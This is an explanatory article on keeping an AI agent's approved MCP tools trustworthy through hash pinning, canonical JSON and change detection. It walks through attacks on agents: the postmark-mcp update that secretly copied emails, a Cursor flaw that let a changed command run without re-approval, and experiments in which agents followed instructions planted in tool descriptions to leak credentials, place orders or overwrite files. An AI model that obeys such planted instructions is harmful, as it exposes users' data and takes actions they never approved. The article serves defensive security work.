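# Checking an AI agent's tools before each call: cryptographic integrity and behavioural baselines

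## How agents find, approve and call tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, mostly through tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a web search, a file edit or a database query. Third parties usually write these functions, often host them, and update them on their own schedule. The agent's user tends to look a tool over once, at installation or when the agent first asks to use it, and the agent may then call it thousands of times.

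Checks before each call are meant to keep the user's one-time approval of a tool valid for later calls. Integrity checks use cryptography to confirm that the tool is still the one the user approved. Behavioural checks compare what the tool does now with its behavioural baseline, a record of what it did while the user trusted it. How effective either check can be depends on how the tool reaches the agent and which parts of it anyone on the user's side can inspect.

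Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A *server* offers tools. A *client*, the software on the agent's side, connects to the server, shows the server's tools to the model and sends the calls. The protocol calls the application that runs the model the "host" and the component inside it that connects to the server the "client", but in everyday use "client" covers both. The MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Japanese trade press article *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* (@IT, 2026) cites a Linux Foundation count of more than 10,000 published servers by December 2025.

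Two invented tools serve as examples. `get_exchange_rate` takes two currency codes and, optionally, a date, and returns a number. It is a small Python program that runs on the user's machine and looks up rates from a public service without changing any data. `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and the message text, and sends the message from the user's account. It runs on the email provider's computers, and no one can recall a message after it is sent.

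### From publication to a single call

The developer of `get_exchange_rate` uploads it to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository from which Python users download code. The provider of `send_email` publishes only a web address. Either tool may also be listed in a catalogue. Docker (2025), which runs one, ties every server it builds to a specific Git commit, a recorded state of the source code.

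Installing a tool usually takes a few lines of configuration. These give an address for a remote tool or a command for a local one, and the command may not specify exactly what code will run. For example, in a thread among users of the Lean proof assistant, to which Nawrocki and Dressler (2025) contributed, the configuration runs a launcher called `uvx` with only a package name, `lean-lsp-mcp`, and no version. `uvx` then downloads the package and starts it.

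The next step is approval (some writers call it admission), when a person or a policy decides that the agent may use the tool. People read the description and perhaps the code if they are careful, or rely on recognising the publisher's name if they are in a hurry. Many clients can also ask again before an individual call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the client show the inputs first. This prompt helps the user catch a wrong recipient or an absurd amount, but it gives no information about the code that is about to run.

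Policies can also miss risks when they rely on the hints a server attaches to a tool, for example that it only reads. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses such hints in its approval decisions, and points out that a tool marked read-only could still read credentials from local files. Because the hints come from the server itself, the specification requires clients to distrust them unless they trust the server.

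To learn what a server offers, the client sends a request called `tools/list`. The server answers with a *tool definition* for each tool: its name, a description, and an input schema that sets out the arguments it takes. (Titles, icons, an output schema and the hints are optional.) The definition of the currency tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_exchange_rate",
  "description": "Get the rate between two currencies, today or on a past date",
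  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Currency code, e.g. EUR" },
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Currency code, e.g. JPY" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Optional, YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The client passes this text to the model, which uses it to choose tools. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, stress that tool descriptions, including the smaller ones inside the schema, are free text that the protocol does not validate. A definition both documents the tool for people and steers the model, so changing its wording can change how the agent behaves.

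Suppose the user asks the agent to email a colleague the yen value of 500 euros. The model requests `get_exchange_rate` with the arguments EUR and JPY. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message containing the tool's name and those arguments. The server runs its code and returns a short text with the rate, which the client passes to the model. The model multiplies the rate by 500, writes the message and requests `send_email`. The client may pause here for the user's consent. The provider's server then sends the email and returns a confirmation.

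The model, server and client each have only part of the information about a tool call. The model has the definitions, the conversation and the returned text. The server gets the tool's name, the arguments and some protocol details. It doesn't get the conversation, as Mikelionis (2026) explains in *What Is an MCP Server?*, though the model can copy parts of it into the arguments. The client handles every message in both directions, but it receives only the server's structured response, not the server's memory or logic. This limit is central to *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of servers that turn hostile.

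### How a client hears that the tools have changed

The protocol is designed for tool lists to change. Until July 2026, a client and a server opened a session with a handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the revision dated 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Each request is now independent, and any of a provider's machines can answer it. This helps with scaling, but it also removes the connection step at which a check would naturally happen, and it means that two calls made a second apart during an update could plausibly reach different versions of `send_email`.

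Under the new rules a server's list of tools may change over time, and it may depend on the user's access rights. It must not differ from one connection to the next, or shift as a side effect of earlier requests. (An honest server will comply. A dishonest one has no technical obstacle to ignoring the rule.)

A client that wants to be notified of changes opens a long-lived stream and requests notices by type. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids the server to send any type the client has not requested. A notice that the tool list has changed doesn't include what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the earlier version. Servers that advertise the feature "should" send these notices but are not required to. If the stream drops, the client can't recover the notices it missed. The reference for Model Context Protocol's Python kit tells clients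 to subscribe again and refetch.

Tool lists also carry an expiry hint, in milliseconds, so that clients can reuse a copy. The specification's example allows five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* calls this value an estimate and lets servers change the list before that time is up. A client that relies on its copy can therefore show the model a tool definition that the server has already replaced.

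All of this concerns only the tool list. If the developer rewrites the code behind `get_exchange_rate` but leaves its definition alone, the list doesn't change, so even an honest server has no notice to send.

### Local and remote servers

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways to carry messages, and the difference is important for checking tools. With a local server, the client launches a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. With a remote server, the client sends web requests to a single address.

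The messages are the same in both cases, but with `get_exchange_rate` the user can inspect more than the messages. Its files are on the user's disk, so a security program can read them, compare them with an earlier copy, and watch which files and network addresses the running process accesses. For `send_email`, the user can inspect only the response. If the provider's server delivered the message and secretly kept a copy for someone else, the confirmation could be identical to one from a server that kept no copy.

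Running locally doesn't by itself make code safer, because local code has whatever access the user has given it. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator whose local MCP servers connected to the firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times in one week. Many tools are also partly local and partly remote. For example, `get_exchange_rate` counts as local but gets its numbers from somebody else's computer.

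### What can change after approval

A *post-approval change* is any change to a tool after the decision to allow it, and it can happen in six places.

| What changes | `get_exchange_rate` (local) | `send_email` (remote) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The description gains a sentence that steers the model | The schema gains a field for a second recipient |
| Code | A new release handles past dates differently | The provider deploys new code; the user receives no files |
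| Dependencies | A library under the tool moves to a new version at the next launch | The same happens on the provider's machines, out of view |
| Launch configuration | Someone edits the command, the version or the environment settings | Someone swaps the access token for a broader one |
| Remote address | Does not apply to the server itself | The entry points to a new address, or the old address leads to a new operator |
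| Service or data behind the tool | The rates service changes its method or publishes errors | The mail system behind the server changes how it stores messages |

A tool's dependencies, the packages by other developers that its code relies on, are the easiest part to overlook. Corelight, a network security company, found that a server in its lab had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although its configuration named one exact release and had not changed. Twenty-three of the server's 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library. According to Help Net Security, the launcher had ignored the project's own list of exact versions and selected versions from PyPI again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two catalogues and its lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public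 registry at every launch, or at each installation or image build. The mechanism doesn't depend on which servers were sampled, but the proportion may not hold elsewhere because this is one vendor's count on a sample it chose.

Most such drift is presumably innocent. In the Lean thread, automatic updates pulled in a newer version of a library that broke the tool, and Dressler fixed it by holding the library at one version. A check that treats every change as an attack would have raised a false alarm over that update.

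A remote tool is often identified only by its address. A web certificate assures the client that it has reached whoever controls that address now. If the domain has changed hands since approval, the new owner can get a valid certificate. Servers include a name for themselves in their responses, but Model Context Protocol's *mcp types* describes that name as self-reported and unverified, and restricts it to display, logging and debugging.

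### Who might cause a harmful change

Security writers call it a *rug pull* when a tool turns malicious after it has been approved. The publisher can do this on purpose. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe an email package, postmark-mcp, that went through fifteen clean versions before an update began to leak message data. Someone who takes over the publisher's account can also release the same update under the same name, and the two cases look alike to the user.

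A dependency's author can affect more tools, with less visibility. Their code runs inside `get_exchange_rate` with all of that tool's access, even if they have never heard of it, and inside every other tool that uses the same library. The operator of a remote host can change a tool most easily. They can alter `send_email` for every user at once, or briefly for a single user, without releasing anything that an outsider could examine.

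These people don't all have the same access. A thief who has the publisher's password but not the signing key can upload a package but can't sign it, which is one reason to store the key separately from the password.

### Hashes, signatures and what "the same" means

A *hash* is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from data of any size, such as a definition, a file or a whole package. The widely used procedure SHA-256 produces 256 bits, written as 64 digits and letters. The same data always give the same hash, while changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A client can therefore store a definition's hash at approval, compute it again before a call, and compare the two to check whether the definition has changed.

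Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who made the data. A *signature* links the data to a publisher, who keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The publisher computes the signature from the private key and the data, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. A stored hash matches only one version of a tool, but a signature lets the user confirm that a new version comes from the same key.

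A matching hash shows that a tool is unchanged, and a valid signature shows that it comes from the same key. Neither shows that the tool is safe. A tool that was harmful when it was approved can keep the same hash indefinitely. So can a program that counts its calls and behaves badly after the first hundred, because its code doesn't change. A security fix makes a tool safer but changes its hash, so the tool fails the comparison.

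A matching hash also means only that the hashed data hasn't changed. Every file of `get_exchange_rate` can match while the rates service returns wrong numbers. For `send_email`, the client can hash only the definition because it doesn't have the code, so the hash would still match if the provider began keeping copies of the mail.

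## Why approval at installation does not cover later calls

Almost six months before anyone reported a real case, security researchers described how an approved tool could turn harmful. An early public account is Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), dated 1 April. Invariant Labs, an agent security company, used "rug pull" in a narrower sense, for a server that changes a tool's description after approval. It compared this to a known problem with package repositories such as PyPI, where attackers had added harmful code to packages that users had reason to trust. It advised *pinning* tools, which means that the client keeps a hash or exact version of what the user approved and refuses anything else.

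Willison (2025), a software developer, passed on the same warning from another writer that April, so Invariant Labs may not have been the first to give it. A week after its first post, Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which added that even clients that initially showed users a tool's description did not tell them when it changed.

These warnings were about descriptions. The first widely reported case was different: the attacker changed the code and left the description alone.

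### An update that copied out email

The package postmark-mcp let an agent send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. Users downloaded it from npm, the main public repository for JavaScript code. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it, the first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every message. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

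A user would have had little chance of noticing the extra address. The model fills in the recipient, subject and text as before. If the client asks the user to approve the call, the prompt shows the right recipient, because the tool's code adds the extra address later. The message arrives, and the tool returns its usual confirmation.

Reading the code at installation wouldn't have helped either. Koi reports that the developer took the code from Postmark's own public repository and that only the one line changed in version 1.0.16. Version 1.0.15 contained no harmful code for a reviewer to find.

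Checking the publisher would have helped. Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. The users were wrong from the start about who had made the tool, and the code changed after they approved it. Only the code change concerns later calls, so postmark-mcp is an imperfect example of approval failing to cover them.

The attack also developed faster than its reputation suggests. The Hacker News (2025) dates the tool's first upload to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September, whereas Koi writes of a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns. All fifteen clean versions came out within about two days, so a long list of releases is a poor measure of how long a tool has behaved well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report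 to 25 September, eight days after the harmful release.

The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that it was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Both figures assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and neither source gives a number of confirmed victims.

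After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies already on people's machines kept forwarding mail until someone removed them.

Some attackers wait much longer. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on tool updates, cites XZ Utils, a widely used compression library for Linux. One of its maintainers spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor, which was discovered in 2024. The preprint also cites event-stream, an npm package. Its original owner handed it over to a new maintainer, who then added code to steal cryptocurrency. Neither was an agent tool, but agent tools reach users through the same kind of channel.

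A release can contain malicious code even if its publisher intends no harm. In November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected npm packages, including an MCP server from Postman. (Postman makes software for working with web services and is unrelated to Postmark.) OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025) attributes the harmful code to the worm, which stole access tokens. A user who had correctly judged Postman to be honest would still have received the harmful code with the affected release.

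### An approval tied to a name

Users of postmark-mcp approved one version and ran another. In the code editor Cursor, users could approve one command and run a completely different one.

Cursor, which has a built-in AI agent, reads MCP settings from a file in the project folder. Each entry has a name, a command to run and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it tied that approval only to the entry's name. If someone changed the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

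Developers often share project folders through a common repository, so one person can approve an entry in a project's settings file and another can change it. Suppose the file has an entry named `exchange-rate` that starts `get_exchange_rate`, and one developer approves it. Later, a colleague, or a thief using the colleague's account, replaces the command with a harmful one. The first developer downloads the latest files, and Cursor runs the new command. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point demonstrated this by replacing a harmless command, after it was approved, with one that gave them control of the machine. Cursor ran the replacement every time the user opened the project.

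They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. When they tested that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

Researchers found this flaw, and no attack is known to have used it. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), includes an assessment of 4 August 2025 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists exploitation as "none". To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed permission to change the shared repository or the ability to write files on the user's machine. Someone who can write files on a machine usually has other ways to do damage, so the shared repository is the more worrying route.

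The correction tied approval to the full text of the entry. That fixes the vulnerability Check Point found, but a tool can change without any edit to its entry. When an entry names a package without a version, as the Lean users' did, a new release can reach the machine without triggering a prompt. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp could have arrived the same way if its entry had named no version.

### Seven agent programs and a changed tool

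Kan and colleagues tested whether seven agent programs detect changes to a tool's code. The programs were Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the main experiment, all seven ran on the same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

The test tool tidied up text in Markdown, a simple formatting language, by removing stray spaces and repeated blank lines. In each task the user asked the agent to clean one document. The harmful variants also tried to achieve one of three goals that had nothing to do with cleaning text:

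- read a file of fake credentials and send its contents to a receiver
- place an order through a test service
- overwrite a research note with specified text

Everything stayed on the researchers' own machine. They counted an attack as successful only if the receiver, the service or the file contained the evidence, regardless of the model's reply. They separately scored whether the user got the complete cleaned text.

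The experiment varied when the harm was introduced and how it was carried out, giving four conditions. The harm was either present when the tool first came up for approval or added later in an update. Either the tool's own code did the harm during a normal call, or the tool's description contained instructions for the model to make an extra call that did it. Each percentage is the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the seven programs and three goals.

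| How the harm happens | Present at first approval | Arrives in an update |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own code does it | 0% | 100% |
| Instructions ask the model to do it | about 3% | 20.2% |

When an update contained harmful code, the attack succeeded in practically every task, and the user still got the complete cleaned text in 99.6% of them. (The more detailed results average 99.9%, or two failures in 2,100 tasks.) The next most successful attack, which delivered instructions through an update, succeeded in 20.2% of tasks, with 96.4% of the cleaning tasks completed.

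The gap between 100% and 20.2% exists because instructions in a description work only if the model follows them and makes the extra call. In most tasks, the model cleaned the text without making that call. Harmful code, by contrast, runs whenever the model calls the tool for its normal purpose.

Results for the instructions varied widely. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, although both used the same model and passed it the updated description. The researchers suspect that the programs' own prompts made the difference. Claude Code's results also depended heavily on the model. For the credentials goal, the success rate was 100% with GLM-5.3-Flash, 49% with Qwen-3.8-27B, and 0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash when that model reasoned before answering. These results don't show which program is safer or how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models.

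The 20.2% also leaves out some damage. For the research note, an attack counted only if the file ended up with the exact text the attacker wanted, although the user loses the note whichever text replaces it. The instructions led the model to overwrite the file in 42.4% of those tasks, usually with the wrong text. Counting every overwritten file would raise the overall figure from 20.2% to about 30%.

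#### How far the result reaches

The 100% result is less surprising than it looks, because running new code that places an order will produce an order. It was uncertain beforehand whether any of the seven programs would stop to ask about the changed code, but none did. They all ran the new version under the permissions granted to the old one.

Some of the programs did ask before individual calls, and the test software answered yes automatically. A human would probably have said yes too, since the tool's name and description hadn't changed and the request was to clean a piece of text.

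The two figures in the column for first approval are low because Kan and colleagues added a review step that the programs don't have by default. The review used part of Cisco's MCP Scanner and a language model to read each tool's code before first use. It kept out the harmful code in all 105 test rounds and the harmful instructions in 95 of 105. Without it, a tool that was harmful from the start could presumably have run as well. The experiment therefore shows what happens when someone reviews a tool carefully once and never again, which is more care than many users take.

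There is little reason to expect reviews to be this reliable in general, because the reviewer judged only three small variants of one program, and nothing in them was disguised. In a much larger test, *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that existing detectors, including Cisco's scanner, missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

The abstract of *Beyond Prompt Injection* reports 97.6% attack success and 95.9% task completion, both lower than in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the averages can be reconstructed by including additional tests. The main experiment covered 21 combinations of program and goal, and Kan and colleagues ran 21 more with other models or settings, all using the credentials goal. Averaging all 42 gives the abstract's 97.6% attack success and its 85.1-point lead over the instruction attack. In the main experiment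 alone, that lead is 79.8 points.

The lowest attack rates among those extra runs were 80%, and in each of those runs the agent also completed only 80% of the cleaning tasks. A test with a different tool, which computed statistics from tables, suggests why. In 33 calls, the model passed the tool badly formed input. The attack failed in those calls only because the tool couldn't read the input, which also kept it from producing the statistics the user wanted.

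The set-up has two further limits. The researchers wrote the test tools themselves, partly to avoid ethical problems with modifying other people's software. They also assumed that the attacker already controlled a tool's releases, and they triggered each update by reloading or restarting the tool, so the study didn't measure how often attackers gain that control or how quickly an update reaches ordinary users. Corelight found that many recommended installations fetch fresh dependencies at every launch, which suggests that updates can reach users very quickly. With a remote tool, the next call runs whatever code the provider has deployed.

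Kan and colleagues also tried to catch the harmful updates by comparing files, reviewing the new code and watching trial runs. Each method either missed some attacks or blocked some harmless updates.

### How often published servers change

If an approval covers only one version of a server, it matters how often servers change. The preprint *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measures this with a census of the public MCP registry, an official catalogue where developers list their servers, as it stood in August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers in the registry, 8,900 had published more than one version, so their entries could be compared over time.

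Of those 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or remote addresses. The table lists the most common changes and the one most relevant to security, a move to another host. A server can appear in several rows.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
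| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change "silent" when the server's identifiers stay the same but its meaning or destination changes. He found at least one such change in 40.6% of the servers. His method counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even a corrected typo. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description, so the figure mostly measures how often developers edit their catalogue text.

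The registry stores this catalogue text, but not the tool definitions the model reads or the code behind the tools. The census therefore can't measure how often definitions or code change, and the true rate of change could well be higher than 51.1%. An update like postmark-mcp 1.0.16, which altered only one line of code, would not count as a change in what the server advertised.

The 370 servers that moved to another host are the closest match to a rug pull in the data. The name in the registry stayed the same, but requests to the listed address would now reach a different machine, possibly with a different operator. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, such as a change of hosting company, and doesn't claim that any were malicious. He is concerned that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and proposes that clients require consent again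 whenever the host changes.

How a move affects existing users depends on their client. A client that looks up the registry name again will find the new host, but one that copied the old address into its settings at installation will keep using it. That address may stop working, or someone else may register the domain if it lapses.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so at least half of them changed on the day they first appeared. That time is counted from a server's first version, and most users presumably install a server later than that, so the median doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a typical user's review describes a server that has already changed the same day. Many of these early changes may be developers correcting mistakes they noticed right after publishing. Someone who installs a server six months after it first appeared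 would need to know how often it changes from then on, which the median doesn't measure.

#### How many servers looked malicious

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness, including tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. He found no cases of tool poisoning. With a sample this large, the true rate of such openly written instructions is probably below 0.03%, or about four of the servers he scanned.

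The most common problem Kraishan found was a server that accepts network connections without checking who is connecting. The scanner flagged this in 9.6% of servers, but the estimate fell to 6.8% after he checked a sample of findings by hand and corrected for false alarms. The corrected estimate for serious weaknesses of all kinds is about 7.6%. He did all the hand-checking alone, so nobody has tested whether a second person would judge the findings the same way.

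The absence of poisoned descriptions is good evidence that crude attacks like those Invariant Labs demonstrated weren't common in the registry, but it's much weaker evidence about updates. The scanner looked for known patterns, so it could have missed cleverly worded instructions. It read code in public repositories, while users often install packages from npm or PyPI that may differ from that code. It also never ran a server or contacted a live one. None of the eight categories covers a tool that secretly sends copies of emails to an outsider, so the scanner might well have passed postmark-mcp 1.0.16.

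Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Kraishan suggests that hasty development explains both and doesn't claim that one causes the other. Even so, frequent changes to a registry entry could be an easy way to spot a server that deserves a closer look.

Popularity was a poorer guide, since the number of GitHub stars a server had was almost uncorrelated with its number of weaknesses. When Kraishan compared servers of similar size and age, popular ones did somewhat better. People who approve a tool because many others use it are relying on a weak signal even at installation.

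### What an approval is still good for

Very little of this evidence suggests that approved tools often turn malicious. The public record contains a handful of cases, the census found no openly poisoned descriptions, and the 100% figure comes from an experiment in which every update was harmful by design. There is much stronger evidence that changes are common and that widely used programs run changed code without checking it again.

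Even a very low rate of attack can matter when nobody checks the updates. An agent with 20 tools that each update weekly receives about 1,000 updates a year. If one update in 100,000 were malicious, the user would have roughly a 1% chance of receiving one in a year, and an organisation running 500 such agents, each with different tools, could expect about five. This rate is invented for the example. Nobody has published a measured one, and neither Kan and colleagues nor Kraishan tried to estimate it.

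Approval is still useful. In the experiment, a single review before first use kept out almost all the tools that were harmful from the start. But an approval is evidence about one version of a tool at one time. It still applies to a later call if the same version runs under the same conditions, and it is much weaker evidence if anything has changed.

Kan and colleagues conclude from this that permission should apply only to the exact code that someone examined, and should lapse when that code changes. Cursor's old design attached permission to a name, and many configurations still attach it to a package name or web address. These names and addresses can stay the same while the tool behind them changes.

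The rule is easier to apply to `get_exchange_rate`, whose files are on the user's disk, than to `send_email`. The user never had an exact version of `send_email` to approve, so the approval covered only the tool's definition, its address and the provider's reputation.

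## Fixing what was approved with cryptographic hashes

To limit a permission to one exact version of a tool, the client needs a record of that version to compare with whatever is about to run. Pinning uses a hash as that record. Comparing hashes is easy. The harder tasks are deciding what to hash and making sure the client checks the same data that the model reads or the machine runs.

### The pinning procedure

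The client carries out the first four steps at approval and the last two before any later use:

1. Choose what the hash covers, such as the tool's definition, its code, or both.
2. Put these data in a *canonical form*, one fixed way of writing them, so that copies with the same content give the same hash.
3. Compute the hash.
4. Store it where the tool cannot write.
5. Before using the tool again, get the current data and repeat steps 2 and 3.
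6. Compare the new hash with the stored one, and refuse the tool if they differ.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong with a local tool. `get_exchange_rate` normally runs under the user's account, so it can change any file the user can change, including a list of hashes in the user's home folder. A tool that rewrote its own entry would pass every later check. Keeping the list under a separate account or on another machine prevents this.

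The client also needs a rule for a missing hash. If it treats a tool with no stored hash as new, an attacker gains as much by deleting the record as by forging it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that sits between agents and MCP servers, describes two change detectors. The first stores separate SHA-256 hashes of each tool's description and schema, and must raise a critical alert if either changes. The second compares whole lists of tools. If it has no earlier list, it stores the current one and reports no change.

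That is unavoidable on a first installation, but the specification also prescribes it when a comparison fails, even though its stated principle is to deny on any error. A client that has an approval on record but can't find the matching hash should refuse the tool. The second detector rates a reworded description as "info", its lowest level, while the first rates the same edit as critical.

Checking takes little time. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), a conference paper on tools whose definitions change, describes a program that sits between client and server and applies checks of this kind. The program added about half a millisecond to each call, including the time to check the call's arguments, and about one millisecond each time the client fetched the tool list. These figures don't include hashing a tool's code, which takes longer for a large package.

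### Canonical form

A server can write the same definition in many ways. MCP uses JSON, a text format in which the order of an object's fields and the spacing between them don't affect the meaning. A server might put `name` before `description` today and after it tomorrow, perhaps because its developer updated a library. The meaning stays the same, but the bytes change, so the hash does too.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, set out a canonical form for JSON that removes such differences:

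- Sort the fields of every object by name, including objects inside other objects.
- Leave out spaces and line breaks between elements.
- Write each number in one standard way, so that `4.50` becomes `4.5`.
- Keep the items of a list in their original order.
- Leave the text inside quotation marks unchanged.
- Encode the result as UTF-8, a standard way of turning text into bytes.

In this form the definition of `get_exchange_rate` becomes a single line, broken here to fit the page:

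```json
{"description":"Get the rate between two currencies, today or on a past date",
"inputSchema":{"properties":{"date":{"description":"Optional, YYYY-MM-DD","type":"string"},
"from":{"description":"Currency code, e.g. EUR","type":"string"},
"to":{"description":"Currency code, e.g. JPY","type":"string"}},
"required":["from","to"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_exchange_rate"}
```

Rundgren and colleagues also forbid an object to contain two fields with the same name. Without this rule, a definition could have two `description` fields. The checking program might read the first and the client the second, and the model would then receive text that nobody had hashed.

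Some false alarms remain. Swapping `from` and `to` in a tool's list of required arguments changes the hash but not the meaning. Order matters in many other JSON lists, so a general rule has to preserve it. Servers may also return tools in a different order from one request to the next. Hashing each tool separately avoids that problem and shows which tool changed.

The program that stores the hash and the program that checks it must follow exactly the same steps. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), a preprint covering 89 days of the public MCP registry, the scanner stripped whitespace from each description before hashing it, but a later comparison hashed the raw text. The mismatch produced 34 false reports of outdated text out of 781.

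A canonical form can also remove too much: converting all text to lower case or dropping punctuation would hide edits that the model can read. RFC 8785 avoids this by leaving text unchanged. It is an informational document, not an internet standard, so developers can choose another form, provided they use the same one everywhere.

### Two changes to the currency tool

Suppose the client stores three hashes when the user approves `get_exchange_rate`:

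- *d* covers the tool definition.
- *p* covers the files in the tool's package.
- *e* covers those files and every installed dependency.

To hash a whole folder, the client lists each file's path next to the hash of its contents, sorts the list, and hashes the list. If the final hash changes, the list shows which file caused the change.

First, the developer changes one word in the description, from "a past date" to "a previous date". The definition's hash changes from *d* to *d′*. The description is normally part of the tool's source code, so the other two hashes change too.

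Now suppose the developer leaves the description alone but changes one line of code, so that the tool rounds rates to four decimal places instead of two. The server still sends the same definition, so its hash is still *d*. Only the hashes that cover the code are different. The table adds a third case, in which the tool's own files stay the same but a library gets a new version.

| Event | Definition | Package | Package and dependencies |
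|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | *d* | *p* | *e* |
| One word changes in the description | *d′* | *p′* | *e′* |
| One line changes in the code | *d* | *p′* | *e′* |
| A library gets a new version | *d* | *p* | *e′* |

The single line that turned postmark-mcp malicious would produce the same pattern as the rounding change. A client that had stored *p* would refuse both updates, and someone would then have to read the new code to tell which one was malicious.

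The package hash covers a tool's description only if the description is fixed in the code. If the program builds its description while it runs, for example from text it downloads, the definition can change even though every file still matches its hash. The client should therefore hash a local tool's definition as well as its code.

### What the hash should cover

Each choice of coverage leaves something out:

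| What the hash covers | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Tool description | Changes to the arguments, the text inside the schema, the hints and the code |
| Full tool definition | Changes to the code, the dependencies and the service behind the tool |
| Package files | New versions of dependencies; changes to the service behind the tool |
| Package files and installed dependencies | Changed launch settings; code or data that the tool downloads while it runs |
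| Launch command | A new release, if the command names no version; new contents in a file that the command names |
| Remote address | A new operator at the same address; new code on the server |

#### Definitions

Hashing only the tool's description is the weakest choice, even for detecting harmful text. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a study of threats to MCP, notes that attackers can also put instructions in the descriptions of individual arguments. These are part of the input schema, so the hash doesn't cover them.

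A tool's arguments can also change. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument that let the agent choose which program interprets the command. If a user had allowed only certain commands, assuming a particular interpreter, that rule would no longer determine what ran once the agent could choose another. A hash of the description would detect this change only if the developer also reworded the description in the same release.

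They also tested mcp-scan, a security scanner from Invariant Labs that hashed only descriptions in the version they used. Their test server removed a restriction from a file-reading tool and added a web address as an argument, but kept the tool's name and description. The scanner gave no warning. (It also used MD5, an older hash procedure for which researchers can construct two different inputs with the same value.)

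Microsoft's first detector covers both the description and the input schema, which is much better, but it leaves out the server's hints about a tool. A client that relies on these hints, as Codex CLI does, should include them in the hash.

Hashing more of a tool's definition leads to more approval requests. To estimate how many, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the next one in the sample. A client that hashed the full definition would have asked for 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, compared with 1,197 for a client that hashed only the input schema. Changes to descriptions or titles alone account for the difference of 807.

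Hashing only the schema would therefore eliminate 40% of the questions. It would also miss every update that changed only the description, and Invariant Labs' original rug pull works by rewording the description. Asking fewer questions doesn't justify missing those updates unless something else checks the descriptions.

The official MCP servers needed about one new approval for every three updates. The 15 popular third-party packages needed about eight per update because a single release often changed many tools, though a client could combine these approvals into one prompt. Ameur and colleagues chose well-known packages rather than a random sample, so the averages may not hold for other servers.

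Bharti's data suggest most servers change less often. About 12% of servers changed some part of their registry entry within 30 days, and 3.3% changed the description. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations did not change during the 89 days, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. However, these figures cover short catalogue entries, not the definitions a model reads.

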